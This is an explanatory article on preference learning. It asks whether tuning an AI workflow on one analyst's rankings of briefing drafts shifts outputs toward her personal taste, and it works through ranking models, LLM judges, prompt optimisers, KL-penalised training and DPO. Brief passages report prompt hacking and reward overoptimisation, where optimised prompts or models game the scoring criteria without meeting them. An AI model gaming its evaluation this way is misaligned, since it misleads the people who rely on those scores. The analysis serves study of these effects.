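# Does tuning an AI workflow on a person's rankings make it drift toward that person's preferences?

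## What does it mean to tune an AI workflow on a person's rankings?

Tuning an AI workflow on a person's rankings means collecting that person's judgements of its outputs and using them to change how it produces the next batch. A workflow here is a chain of AI steps (prompts, retrieval, drafting, judging, selection) that produces an output. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to improve such chains, uses the word in almost the same way, for "an executable organization of multiple steps". The evaluator is the person whose rankings or scores guide the changes. A round is one cycle in which the workflow produces outputs, the evaluator ranks them, and somebody adjusts the workflow.

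Suppose an analyst uses such a workflow to draft briefings. A language model (a program trained to produce text) searches an archive and writes the drafts. Each week the analyst lists 20 drafts in a spreadsheet, ranks them from 1 to 20, and sometimes adds a remark, such as "buried the point". She or a colleague then adjusts the workflow based on the spreadsheet before it writes the next week's drafts. Some drafts are short and lead with a recommendation (style A), while others are longer and keep the caveats (style B). Both can be accurate and rest on the same sources. If the analyst tends to rank A above B, the question is how ten or twenty weeks of these adjustments would change the briefings, and whether that would be a problem.

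Tuning an AI workflow on a person's judgments is an ordinary practice. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes how a consultant who has helped over 30 companies set up their evaluations did it with a spreadsheet. The consultant sent Phillip Carter, the domain expert at the software company Honeycomb, rows of database queries that an AI feature had written, each with a verdict and a critique from an LLM judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs in the evaluator's place). Carter added his own verdicts and critiques, the consultant revised the judge's prompt, and they repeated the process.

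OpenAI turned much the same loop into a product. In OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, a developer marks rows Good or Bad, adds written critiques and receives a rewritten prompt. The documentation suggests repeating the process on the new prompt. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the platform underlying this dataset-based version. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a more automated loop, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts or written comments accumulate until a controller program determines that there is enough feedback to justify rewriting an LLM judge's prompt.

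These systems mostly collect verdicts, while the analyst gives ranks. A rank shows only that the analyst ranked one draft above another. The best draft of a bad week still gets a 1, and whoever adjusts the workflow may mistake it for an example worth copying.

### What the rankings can change

Five parts of the briefing workflow are open to adjustment:

- The prompt text. The colleague notices that the top drafts opened with the recommendation and adds an instruction to do so.
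- The examples in the prompt. Last week's three best drafts go in as patterns to imitate.
- An LLM judge. The analyst's ranked drafts and remarks become its instructions and worked examples, and it can then grade two hundred drafts where she would read twenty.
- The rule that selects drafts. The workflow writes several versions of each briefing and forwards one, and the rankings alter which one.
- The model weights, meaning the numbers inside the language model that training sets. Further training on the analyst's preferred drafts changes the model's habits even when the prompt is silent about them.

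Teams often change several of these together. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide presents evaluation, prompt writing and further training as a single "flywheel of feedback".

Changing any part of the workflow also affects runs that the person never ranked. Yue and colleagues distinguish a workflow's reusable template from the trace that a single run leaves. The analyst ranks drafts from particular runs, on this week's subjects, but her colleague edits the template. Her preference about 20 drafts then becomes a rule for briefings she has not seen, on subjects where she might have judged differently. Tuning is worth doing because it generalises in this way, but the same generalisation can spread an accidental feature of her rankings.

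Estimating what someone values from their choices, rankings or comparisons is called preference learning. The analyst's spreadsheet is a very small case of it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, is a much larger one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used those rankings to build a reward model, which gives any output a score, and then trained the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The ranking and training can be repeated on the improved model's outputs. Ouyang and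 colleagues say their models follow the preferences of the hired labelers and of the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, not "human values" at large. In the briefing example, the preferences are those of one analyst.

### What one person's ranking contains

The analyst's rankings partly reflect shared quality, the part of an output's merit on which competent evaluators would agree. For example, misstating a budget figure makes a briefing worse for any reader. Her rankings also reflect evaluator-specific taste, the stable part of one evaluator's judgements that other competent evaluators do not share. If styles A and B would serve equally well, her preference for A is taste.

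The distinction has a formal counterpart. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points to a family of models that represent each user's reward through shared factors and user-specific coefficients. Take two factors, accuracy and brevity, and let the analyst's score for a draft be

3 × accuracy + 2 × brevity,

while an equally competent colleague scores it

3 × accuracy − 1 × brevity.

The analyst and her colleague give accuracy the same weight, so it counts as shared quality. They have opposite preferences about brevity, so that difference is taste. With enough of the analyst's rankings, and the factors known, one could work out that she weighs accuracy and brevity three to two. But one couldn't tell from her rankings alone that the weight on accuracy is shared and the weight on brevity is her own, because that requires asking the colleague.

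Majority support doesn't make a preference a matter of shared quality either, if competent people still disagree about it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a group of annotators in which 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, which is nearly the choice between A and B. A system trained on the average favors directness and serves the 40% badly.

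Some disagreement that looks like a difference in taste comes from an unclear question. In Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another bright colours. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about "helpful", which can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the analyst thinks a "useful briefing" lets the reader decide today, and her colleague thinks it lets the reader defend the decision next year, they will rank A and B in opposite orders without differing in taste. The remedy is to clarify the criterion. Asking the analyst to rank the same drafts again would not reveal the problem, because she would give the same answer.

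The word "stable" in the definition of taste also matters, because a full ranking can include orderings on which the analyst has no settled view. Ranking 20 drafts commits her to 190 pairwise orderings. She probably has real views on the few best and the few worst, but she has to order the ones in between too. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was salient. They accept that judgements between clearly better and clearly worse outputs often rest on stable preferences. The analyst's ordering of the middle drafts is less likely to. If she would order drafts 9 to 14 differently next month, or under a differently worded heading, that order is noise, and tuning on it fits the workflow to the circumstances in which she ranked the drafts rather than to her taste.

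### Four things "drift toward the evaluator" can mean

Someone who complains that the briefing workflow has drifted toward the analyst may be describing any of four changes, and each calls for a different response.

The workflow may have learned the criteria the evaluator meant to teach. Suppose she keeps giving low rankings to drafts that cite a press release when the original report was in the archive. After some rounds, the drafts cite the report, so the outputs have moved toward the evaluator in the way everyone wanted. She may never have written this criterion down. The hamel.dev guide gives this as one reason to involve an expert: reviewing outputs brings out expectations the expert could not fully articulate beforehand.

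Alternatively, the workflow may have adapted to her taste. She ranks A above B week after week, her colleague copies the top drafts into the prompt as examples, and the workflow stops producing drafts like B, which include caveats, although nobody decided that briefings should omit them. System drift is a shift in outputs toward an evaluator's particular taste beyond what the task calls for.

Third, tuning can exploit errors in the learned score or lapses in the evaluator's attention. If the analyst's favourites in the first month happened to have a number in the opening sentence, the LLM judge may mark up any draft that opens with a number, relevant or not, and the selection rule then forwards more of them. Gârbacea describes this pattern in reward models, where outputs come to score highly without satisfying the people whose preferences the score represents. Similarly, if the analyst is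 reading only first paragraphs by the fifteenth draft, drafts with a confident opening and a thin body rise in her ranking, and tuning produces more of them. Neither case requires intent, because the workflow simply repeats whatever scores well. One way to tell such exploitation from taste is to give the analyst an hour with the draft and the sources. If she still prefers the draft, the preference is hers, but if she is embarrassed by her ranking, the workflow had exploited something she had skipped or missed.

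Finally, the analyst's own judgment may have changed. In January she ranked a style B draft fourth. In April, after three months of mostly short briefings, she finds the same draft slow and would rank it twelfth. This is evaluator drift, a change over time in how the same evaluator judges the same output. It includes criteria drift, in which the evaluator adds, drops or reinterprets criteria after seeing outputs. Evaluator drift can be an improvement. Carter, at Honeycomb, said that reading the judge's critiques showed him "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". The workflow can also cause the drift, if reading mostly style A drafts is what made style B seem slow.

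The spreadsheet may show that the analyst prefers this month's drafts to last month's, or that the judge agrees with her more often. Neither result alone shows whether the workflow has learned to check its sources or has adapted to her skimming.

### When movement toward the evaluator is wanted

If the analyst is the only reader, the workflow is in effect her personal assistant, and her liking for style A is part of the task. Short drafts save her time, and a second evaluator's opinion of them doesn't matter. An assistant that still gave her long briefings after ten rounds would be doing its job badly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) takes the same view of personalised responses in general, arguing that their quality should ideally be judged by the user they are meant for.

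If the same briefings go to a committee, its members lose the caveats because the analyst, who isn't on the committee, finds them tedious. The members didn't rank any briefings, and the spreadsheet records only the analyst's satisfaction, which rises every week.

Practical advice is divided on how far to rely on one evaluator. The hamel.dev guide recommends a single principal expert and says that satisfying this expert is what matters. Willison (2024), a programmer who summarised the guide, says the reason is to keep scores consistent. Chrome for Developers accepts one expert as a quick start but warns that "your judge will inherit the person's biases", and recommends three or more. Consistent scoring reduces noise but doesn't reduce the influence of the evaluator's taste, and a consistent evaluator probably passes on her taste more efficiently than an inconsistent one.

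The single-expert advice is most convincing for work like Honeycomb's, where a query largely does or does not retrieve what the user asked for, so most of what the expert knows is about quality that other people would recognize too. Even there, in one example critique, the expert fails an hourly count because it covers only one hour and asks for at least ten, which looks more like a convention than a fact. Briefings leave far more room for such conventions. As a partial check, the guide recommends that teams that must rely on their leadership as the expert regularly test the leadership's assumptions against feedback from real users.

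One person's taste can be appropriate in work meant for other people. The same guide mentions AI News, a news digest whose editor has been through a similar process hundreds of times. Although the committee did not ask for one person's taste, readers of a digest may well want its editor's, and if so, reflecting it is part of the task.

Being the only reader does not justify every change toward the analyst's preferences either. Gârbacea proposes that style, tone, verbosity and format may follow the individual, that value-laden subjects need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and that factual accuracy and effects on third parties must stay the same for everyone. This is a normative proposal, and people will dispute where the lines fall, but it shows why the choice between A and B is awkward. Length may follow the analyst's preference, but a shorter briefing can leave out a caveat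 that is a fact. If the workflow cuts only filler, it has moved toward her in style. If it cuts the caveat that the estimate rests on a single quarter's data, the briefing has become less accurate, and she may rank it first because she cannot see what is missing.

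## How do rankings become changes in the system?

Tuning involves guessing what the analyst would think of drafts she hasn't seen. Her colleague can do this by looking for a pattern in the spreadsheet. Statistical methods give the drafts scores that best account for her ranking, then use those scores to predict her next ranking.

### From a ranking to scores

The usual first step is to break the ranking into pairs. Five drafts give 10 pairs, and the analyst's 20 give 190. These pairs are not independent. If she puts draft 1 above draft 2 and draft 2 above draft 3, then draft 1 ranks above draft 3 even if she never compared them. Twenty drafts have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, or roughly 2^61, so a full ranking holds at most as much information as 61 yes-or-no answers. Treating the 190 pairs as independent answers overstates the evidence about threefold.

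While building InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning it fitted the training outputs too closely and predicted new comparisons less well. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

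The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns pairs into scores. It gives each draft a score s and sets the probability that draft A beats draft B at

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

Only the gap between the scores matters, because adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. The odds that A wins are exp(gap) to 1. Suppose the analyst has compared a style A draft with a style B draft on each of ten subjects, and A has won eight times. The odds are 4 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

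A reward model extends this to drafts that nobody has ranked. It computes s from the text, and training minimizes the average of −ln P(winner beats loser) over the recorded pairs. A pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 1.39 contributes 0.22, while a pair that it orders incorrectly with the same gap contributes 1.61. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. It also stresses that the score is a proxy built from comparisons, not a measurement.

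With only ten comparisons, the usual 95% interval around the gap of 1.39 runs from about −0.2 to 2.9. That range includes zero, so the analyst may have no preference between the styles. If A won 80 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 0.9 and 1.9.

The fitted Bradley-Terry gap reflects how consistently she chooses, not how much she cares. If she likes A only slightly better but picks it every time, the gap will be larger than if she cares a great deal but her choice varies from case to case. If A wins all ten comparisons, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes those results slightly more probable. Implementations often add a small penalty for extreme values to keep the estimate finite.

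The model assumes that one score per draft can explain every choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning, describes two ways this assumption can fail. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities stand out in different comparisons. A column of ranks hides such cycles because the analyst has to put the three drafts in some order. The assumption also fails when the data mix people with different preferences. For example, the analyst weighs brevity at +2 and the colleague weighs it at −1. If two drafts are equally accurate and A is briefer by 0.7, the gap between their scores is 1.4 for the analyst and −0.7 for the colleague, so the analyst picks A about 80% of the time and the colleague about 33%. When their verdicts are pooled in equal numbers, A wins 57% of the time, and the fitted gap is about 0.3, a mild preference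 for A that neither of them has. If nobody recorded who gave which verdict, pairs alone cannot show that there were two kinds of evaluator. According to the review, this requires rankings of at least three responses.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a whole ranking as a series of choices. The evaluator picks the best draft from all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a draft is exp(s) for that draft divided by the sum of exp(s) over the drafts still available. If exp(s) is 4, 2 and 1 for three drafts, the chance of ranking them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. With two drafts, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The model treats a ranking of five drafts as four choices, because the last place is automatic, instead of counting its 10 overlapping pairs as separate facts.

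Neither model can correct for rankings that compare drafts on different subjects. If the analyst's 20 drafts cover 20 subjects, a dull draft on an important subject may outrank a good draft on a trivial one, and the fitted scores will attribute the subject's effect to the prose. Having the workflow write several drafts of each briefing and ranking them within each subject avoids this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons within one prompt carry no information about whether that prompt is harder than another.

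Scores from 1 to 7 aren't a safe substitute for ranks either. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of individual answers and direct choices between the same answers. The order implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choice in 58% of comparisons. Different people had supplied the ratings and the choices, which could explain part of this, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks and its ratings and choices disagreed 59.4% of the time. Inconsistent pairs tended to be closer in perceived quality. The human annotators also seemed to favour denser answers when rating them individually and more accurate answers when comparing two side by side. So whether the analyst enters scores or ranks in the spreadsheet can affect which preferences the workflow picks up.

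### Editing the prompt and building a judge

The simplest way to change the workflow is for the colleague to add an instruction, such as the one to open with the recommendation, without using the scores. The instruction reflects which version the analyst tended to prefer, but not how often. She preferred A in 8 cases out of 10, yet a capable model will follow the instruction nearly every time, including on the kinds of subject where she preferred B. The instruction can include exceptions, but only ones the colleague has noticed.

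Hand-editing is still common, and the consultant behind the hamel.dev guide prefers it for judge prompts, having had little luck with automatic optimisers. But *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) cites a study in which practitioners failed to document 78% of their prompt changes. Without a record, people may not remember after ten rounds which week's ranking led to which line of the prompt.

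A team can also teach an LLM judge to grade as the evaluator would. The hamel.dev guide recommends a procedure called "critique shadowing", which was used in the Honeycomb example. The expert starts with about 30 outputs from a varied set of inputs, gives each a pass or a fail, and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. The team fixes any obvious errors straight away. It then puts some of the outputs, verdicts and critiques into the judge's prompt as worked examples and revises the prompt until the judge agrees well enough with the expert. The team then uses the judge to grade more outputs and find which kinds of input fail most often.

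At Honeycomb, the judge and the expert agreed on more than 90% of queries after three iterations. That figure was informative because about half of the queries were failures. If 95% of outputs deserved a pass, a judge that passed everything would agree with the expert 95% of the time. When failures are rare, the guide recommends measuring precision (the share of outputs failed by the judge that are real failures) and recall (the share of real failures the judge catches). It also recommends calculating error rates only on unseen data, since a judge will look better on the examples that shaped its prompt.

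Software companies now sell or distribute tools that automate the revision. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes one for MLflow, a toolkit for developing and monitoring AI applications. An LLM judge grades recorded runs, experts correct its grades, and a function called align() produces a revised judge. Databricks asks for at least 10 runs and recommends 50 to 100, with at least 30% negative examples and several expert reviewers. It claims that the process improves agreement with human assessments by 30% to 50%, but the documentation gives no data to support this. The sample code for checking the revised judge uses only the first human verdict it finds for each run, so a second reviewer's disagreement would not affect the result.

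A better judge changes the briefings only when another step acts on its grades. That step may be an automatic prompt optimiser, as in *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy*, a worked example from Explosion, the company that makes the annotation tool Prodigy. One person assessed 30 machine-written summaries of clinical cases for accuracy, completeness and conciseness. An LLM judge using the same three criteria had a rank correlation of 0.28 with that person's scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The optimiser then used the person's written comments to help rewrite the summariser's prompt to raise the judge's score.

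On 100 test cases, the judge's average score rose from 53.90 to 68.07, while BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity to a reference summary, rose only from 87.19 to 87.27. The final evaluation relied on these two automatic scores. It shows that optimisation raised the judge's scores, but it's weak evidence that the person would have liked the new summaries better, because the correlation between the judge's scores and the person's was low, and 30 summaries are too few to rule out a true correlation of zero. The formula for the person's score also gave completeness a weight of 0.5 and accuracy 0.3, whereas the judge's instructions reversed the two weights. Explosion may well be right that accuracy should come first in clinical summaries, but the reversal meant that the optimiser was targeting a different score from the one used to check the judge.

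A workflow can also use a judge or reward model to select outputs. In best-of-n, the workflow writes n drafts and forwards the one with the highest score. Suppose half of all drafts are in style A and the judge always scores A higher. If the workflow writes four drafts, it forwards style B only when all four are B, which happens 1 time in 16. Selection therefore raises the share of A among forwarded drafts from 50% to 94% without changing the prompt or the model.

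Bansal and colleagues used best-of-n to compare reward models trained on rankings with reward models trained on ratings, with GPT-3.5-Turbo providing both kinds of feedback. When people judged the selected answers by direct comparison, the ranking-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers one at a time, the ranking-trained model gained 4 points and the rating-trained model 5. An analyst who tunes by ranking and then tests by ranking may therefore see a larger improvement than a different kind of test would show.

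### Searching for a prompt by pairwise choice

The evaluator's choices can also guide a search through many prompts. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai et al., 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, APOHF. A language model first generates candidate prompts from a few examples of the task. In each round, the system picks two prompts, shows the user one response from each, and asks which is better. A small neural network, fitted to all the choices so far, predicts a Bradley-Terry score for each prompt. The system then pairs the prompt that has the highest predicted score with another chosen for a combination of high predicted score and high uncertainty, so the search uses earlier choices while still testing untried prompts.

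APOHF found better instructions than three other search methods, averaged over 30 tasks. Lin and colleagues simulated the user in those tests. They calculated how accurately each prompt solved the task, then drew preferences at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those scores. Because these preferences were based only on accuracy, the experiment supports the claim that the search is efficient but cannot show how it would respond to an evaluator's taste for short briefings.

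Later methods removed the human from the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues describe PDO (2025), which uses an LLM's preferences in a similar search. Their own method, PrefPO, starts from a prompt and written criteria. It draws two prompts from a pool, generates outputs from both, and asks an LLM which outputs better meet the criteria and why. This LLM doesn't see the prompts. PrefPO then uses another LLM call to rewrite the losing prompt based on this feedback, and adds the new version to the pool. In the main experiments, this process ran for 15 iterations.

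Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on 148 difficult instruction-following prompts, with GPT-4o doing the tasks and GPT-5 comparing and rewriting. The optimised prompts succeeded 82.4% of the time, against 84.5% for TextGrad, a rival method that also rewrites prompts from LLM critiques. TextGrad's prompts grew to up to 14.7 times their original length, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO. The researchers also looked for prompt hacking, where a prompt games the evaluation criteria without really satisfying them. A separate LLM flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's. Even 37% is high, though it depends on one model's judgments.

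With PrefPO, the analyst would write criteria instead of ranking outputs, and an LLM would judge whether A or B meets them better. If she wrote "useful to a decision-maker", the prompts would move toward the LLM's interpretation of that phrase. They might drift at least as much as before, but toward the LLM's preferences instead of hers.

### Training the model, and how far it moves

The remaining routes change the model's weights. One is the reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, in which the reward model scores many thousands of outputs without further human judgements. To limit overoptimisation, Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the human judgement it is meant to predict stops improving or falls.

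The penalty makes it possible to calculate how far an ideal training run would move. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes output y, p(y) the probability under the tuned model, and s(y) the score. Training tries to maximise the average, over outputs from the tuned model, of

s(y) − β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation of the best p. Define a distribution

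q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives s(y) = β × ln(q(y) / p₀(y)) + β × ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β × ln Z − β × (average of ln(p(y) / q(y))).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are identical. The optimum is therefore p = q, which means an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score / β).

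To apply this to the briefings, treat all style A drafts as one option and all style B drafts as another, with the gap of 1.39 between them. If the starting model writes each half of the time, the tuned model writes A and B in the odds exp(1.39 / β) to 1:

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of style A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

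The analyst's preference is the same in every row. At β = 1 the workflow writes A exactly as often as she chose it, and at β = 0.5 it writes A more often. Whoever sets β therefore decides how much a given preference changes the briefings, and that person may have no view on briefings. One can check the β = 1 row by setting B's score to 0 and computing the objective, which is 0.69 at 50% style A, 0.92 at 80% and 0.84 at 94%. Beyond 80%, the penalty grows faster than the score.

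The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote style A only 10% of the time, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same gap with β = 1 would bring them to 4 to 9, a share of 31%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, where the starting model is the prior, the scores are the evidence, and β controls how heavily the evidence counts.

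With no penalty, even a gap of 0.01 would be enough to eliminate style B. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie for first. They point out that this happens even when the score captures human preferences perfectly, because maximising an average score does not reward variety. Real training runs only approximate these optima, partly because the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, so the table is better as a guide to direction and rough size than as a forecast.

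Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula for s(y), which expresses the score through the tuned and starting models' probabilities. The term with Z is the same for two outputs to the same prompt, so it disappears from the gap between them. Substituting that gap into Bradley-Terry gives a loss that depends only on the language model:

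−ln σ(β × ln(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − β × ln(p(loser) / p₀(loser))),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and takes a larger step where the model currently orders the pair wrongly. When the authors removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

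*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built into DPO through the reference to the starting model. The constraint can give less protection than this suggests when the evaluator is very consistent. If A wins 8 comparisons out of 10, the loss is lowest at the shares in the table. If A wins all 10, the loss keeps falling as A's share rises toward 100%, whatever β is, and only something else, such as ending training early, will stop the rise. A small dataset from one evaluator with firm preferences can easily contain such one-sided results.

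According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO inherits the aggregation problem of reward modelling, because it replaces an explicit reward model with an implicit one and adds no theory of whose preferences should count. A system tuned with DPO on the pooled verdicts of the analyst and her colleague would move toward the same compromise gap of 0.3.

### The spreadsheet beside a reward-modelling pipeline

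The analyst's loop and the InstructGPT pipeline differ in scale and in the checks around the step from rankings to preferences.

| | Analyst's spreadsheet, with prompt edits | InstructGPT pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 1 | About 40 |
| Rankings | 20 drafts a week | 4 to 9 outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts |
| Tests with other evaluators | None unless somebody arranges them | Separate labelers, and tests across groups of labelers |
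| Charge for moving away from the start | None | KL penalty |
| Form of what the system learned | Instructions and examples in plain language | Weights of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and of the tuned model |

Twenty weeks of ranking would give the analyst 3,800 overlapping pairs. The InstructGPT rankings contain at least 198,000.

Ouyang and colleagues had many evaluators, so they could test how much their reward model depended on particular people. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers outside them. This is some reassurance that most of what the models learned reflected shared standards of quality, although the labelers had passed the same screening test and followed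 the same instructions, so they were more alike than a random group of readers. This test isn't possible with a single evaluator. The colleague can hold back some of the analyst's drafts for testing, but a judge that has learned her taste will do well on those too.

Prompt editing has no equivalent of the KL penalty. The closest prompt-search method is PrefPO-Minimal, a variant in which Singhal and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to make only minimal changes. This keeps the prompt's text close to the original, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the outputs change. Even small changes in wording sometimes alter a model's performance dramatically. For example, adding "be brief" to the analyst's prompt could remove most of the caveats from the briefings.

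One advantage of the spreadsheet loop is that people can read much of what it has learned, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. A committee member who sees "Open with the recommendation and omit minor caveats" can object to it, and deleting the line largely undoes its effect. The advantage is smaller when the colleague pastes in the analyst's favourite drafts as examples, since the model may imitate features that neither of them noticed. It is also smaller when an optimiser writes the prompt, which can be much longer than it needs to be. In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, TextGrad and PrefPO both produced prompts that passed every check, but TextGrad's was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350.

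## Does a single round pull the system toward the person who ranked?

One round usually pulls the workflow at least a little toward the evaluator's taste. The drafts the analyst ranks highest tend to be better than average, but they also tend to suit her, and the adjustment reinforces both qualities. The size of the pull depends mostly on how much the drafts differ in quality and how much competent evaluators disagree about them.

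### Quality, taste and noise

Suppose the analyst scores each draft, and write her score as

score = quality + taste + noise.

Here quality means shared quality, taste means her evaluator-specific taste, and noise is the part that would change if she ranked the drafts on another day. Each averages to zero across the drafts.

If she scores the same drafts many times, the noise averages out because it raises scores as often as it lowers them. Her taste remains, because she prefers short drafts every time. Her average scores therefore approach quality + taste. As with her weights on accuracy and brevity, we can't separate the two using her scores alone, even with another year of rankings.

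Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a formal version of this. They consider a preference model trained on n comparisons from each of m raters, and they limit how far its error on those comparisons can differ from its error across the whole population. The limit depends on the term

(W / n + B) / m,

where W is how much the model's error varies within one rater's comparisons and B is how much its average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink W / n but leave B alone. If W and B are equal, the term is about 100 times larger for 200 comparisons from one rater than for one comparison from each of 200 raters. This is an upper limit on the discrepancy, so the real one may be much smaller.

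Suppose the workflow writes 20 drafts of the same briefing and forwards the one the analyst scores highest. Each score is the sum of quality, taste and noise, which are independent and normally distributed across the drafts, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Her scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.64 above the mean. Under these assumptions, each component contributes in proportion to its variance, so on average 1.32 of the 2.64 comes from quality, 0.66 from taste and 0.66 from noise.

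A draft with 1.32 units of quality is better than about 91% of the drafts the workflow writes, so the round did improve quality. The 0.66 units of noise are luck, so if the analyst scored the winner again, she would give it 1.98 on average. A colleague whose taste is unrelated to hers would give it 1.32, which is two thirds of the improvement she sees. Even a reader with exactly the opposite taste would give it 0.66, which is still better than a draft picked at random.

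Other variances give quite different results:

| Case | Variance of quality, taste, noise | Quality gained | Taste gained | Correlation between two evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The same, with the noise removed | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Evaluators largely agree | 1, 0.05, 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Drafts are all about equally good | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

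The last column assumes two evaluators whose tastes are unrelated and equally strong. The correlation between their scores then equals the share of the variance that comes from quality.

Removing the noise, for example by having the analyst rank more carefully, increases both gains and leaves their ratio at 2 to 1. When evaluators largely agree, there is almost no individual taste to pick up, so moving toward the analyst's preferences is nearly the same as moving toward what any competent reader wants. When the drafts are all about equally good, taste decides most of the ranking, and a reader with the opposite taste would find the winning draft worse than a random one.

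The independence assumption may well fail for the briefings. If short drafts more often leave out a caveat that every reader would want, the analyst's taste is negatively correlated with quality. With a correlation of −0.4, the first row's gains fall to 1.12 and 0.34. The calculation also assumes that all 20 drafts are on one subject, since otherwise the subject's importance would affect the score too.

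These gains belong to the winning draft. Next week's drafts gain only as much as the adjustment carries over from it. If a third carries over, the average draft gains 0.44 in quality and 0.22 in taste. The adjustment can also overshoot. For example, a blanket instruction to be brief would make drafts even shorter than the winning one.

### Tests on people the model had not seen

If a model has learned one group's habits, it should do worse on examples from other people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* with BERT, an early language model, on three datasets written by paid annotators. For each dataset, they withheld all of five annotators' examples, trained on everyone else's, and compared accuracy on the withheld examples with accuracy on a random sample of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of annotators.

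On OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 people, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points for every group. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for roughly half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and up to 5 on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

To check whether the withheld annotators had written harder questions, the researchers took the most prolific annotators one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, which difficulty alone would not explain. On MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples, accuracy hardly changed.

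*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) replicated the poor generalisation on 1,225 reading questions from 73 annotators. Generalisation was even worse when the training examples came from annotators who took shortcuts, such as spending little time or copying phrases from the passage. Some of what a model learns from a person therefore reflects haste, which is more like the analyst's skimming than her preferences.

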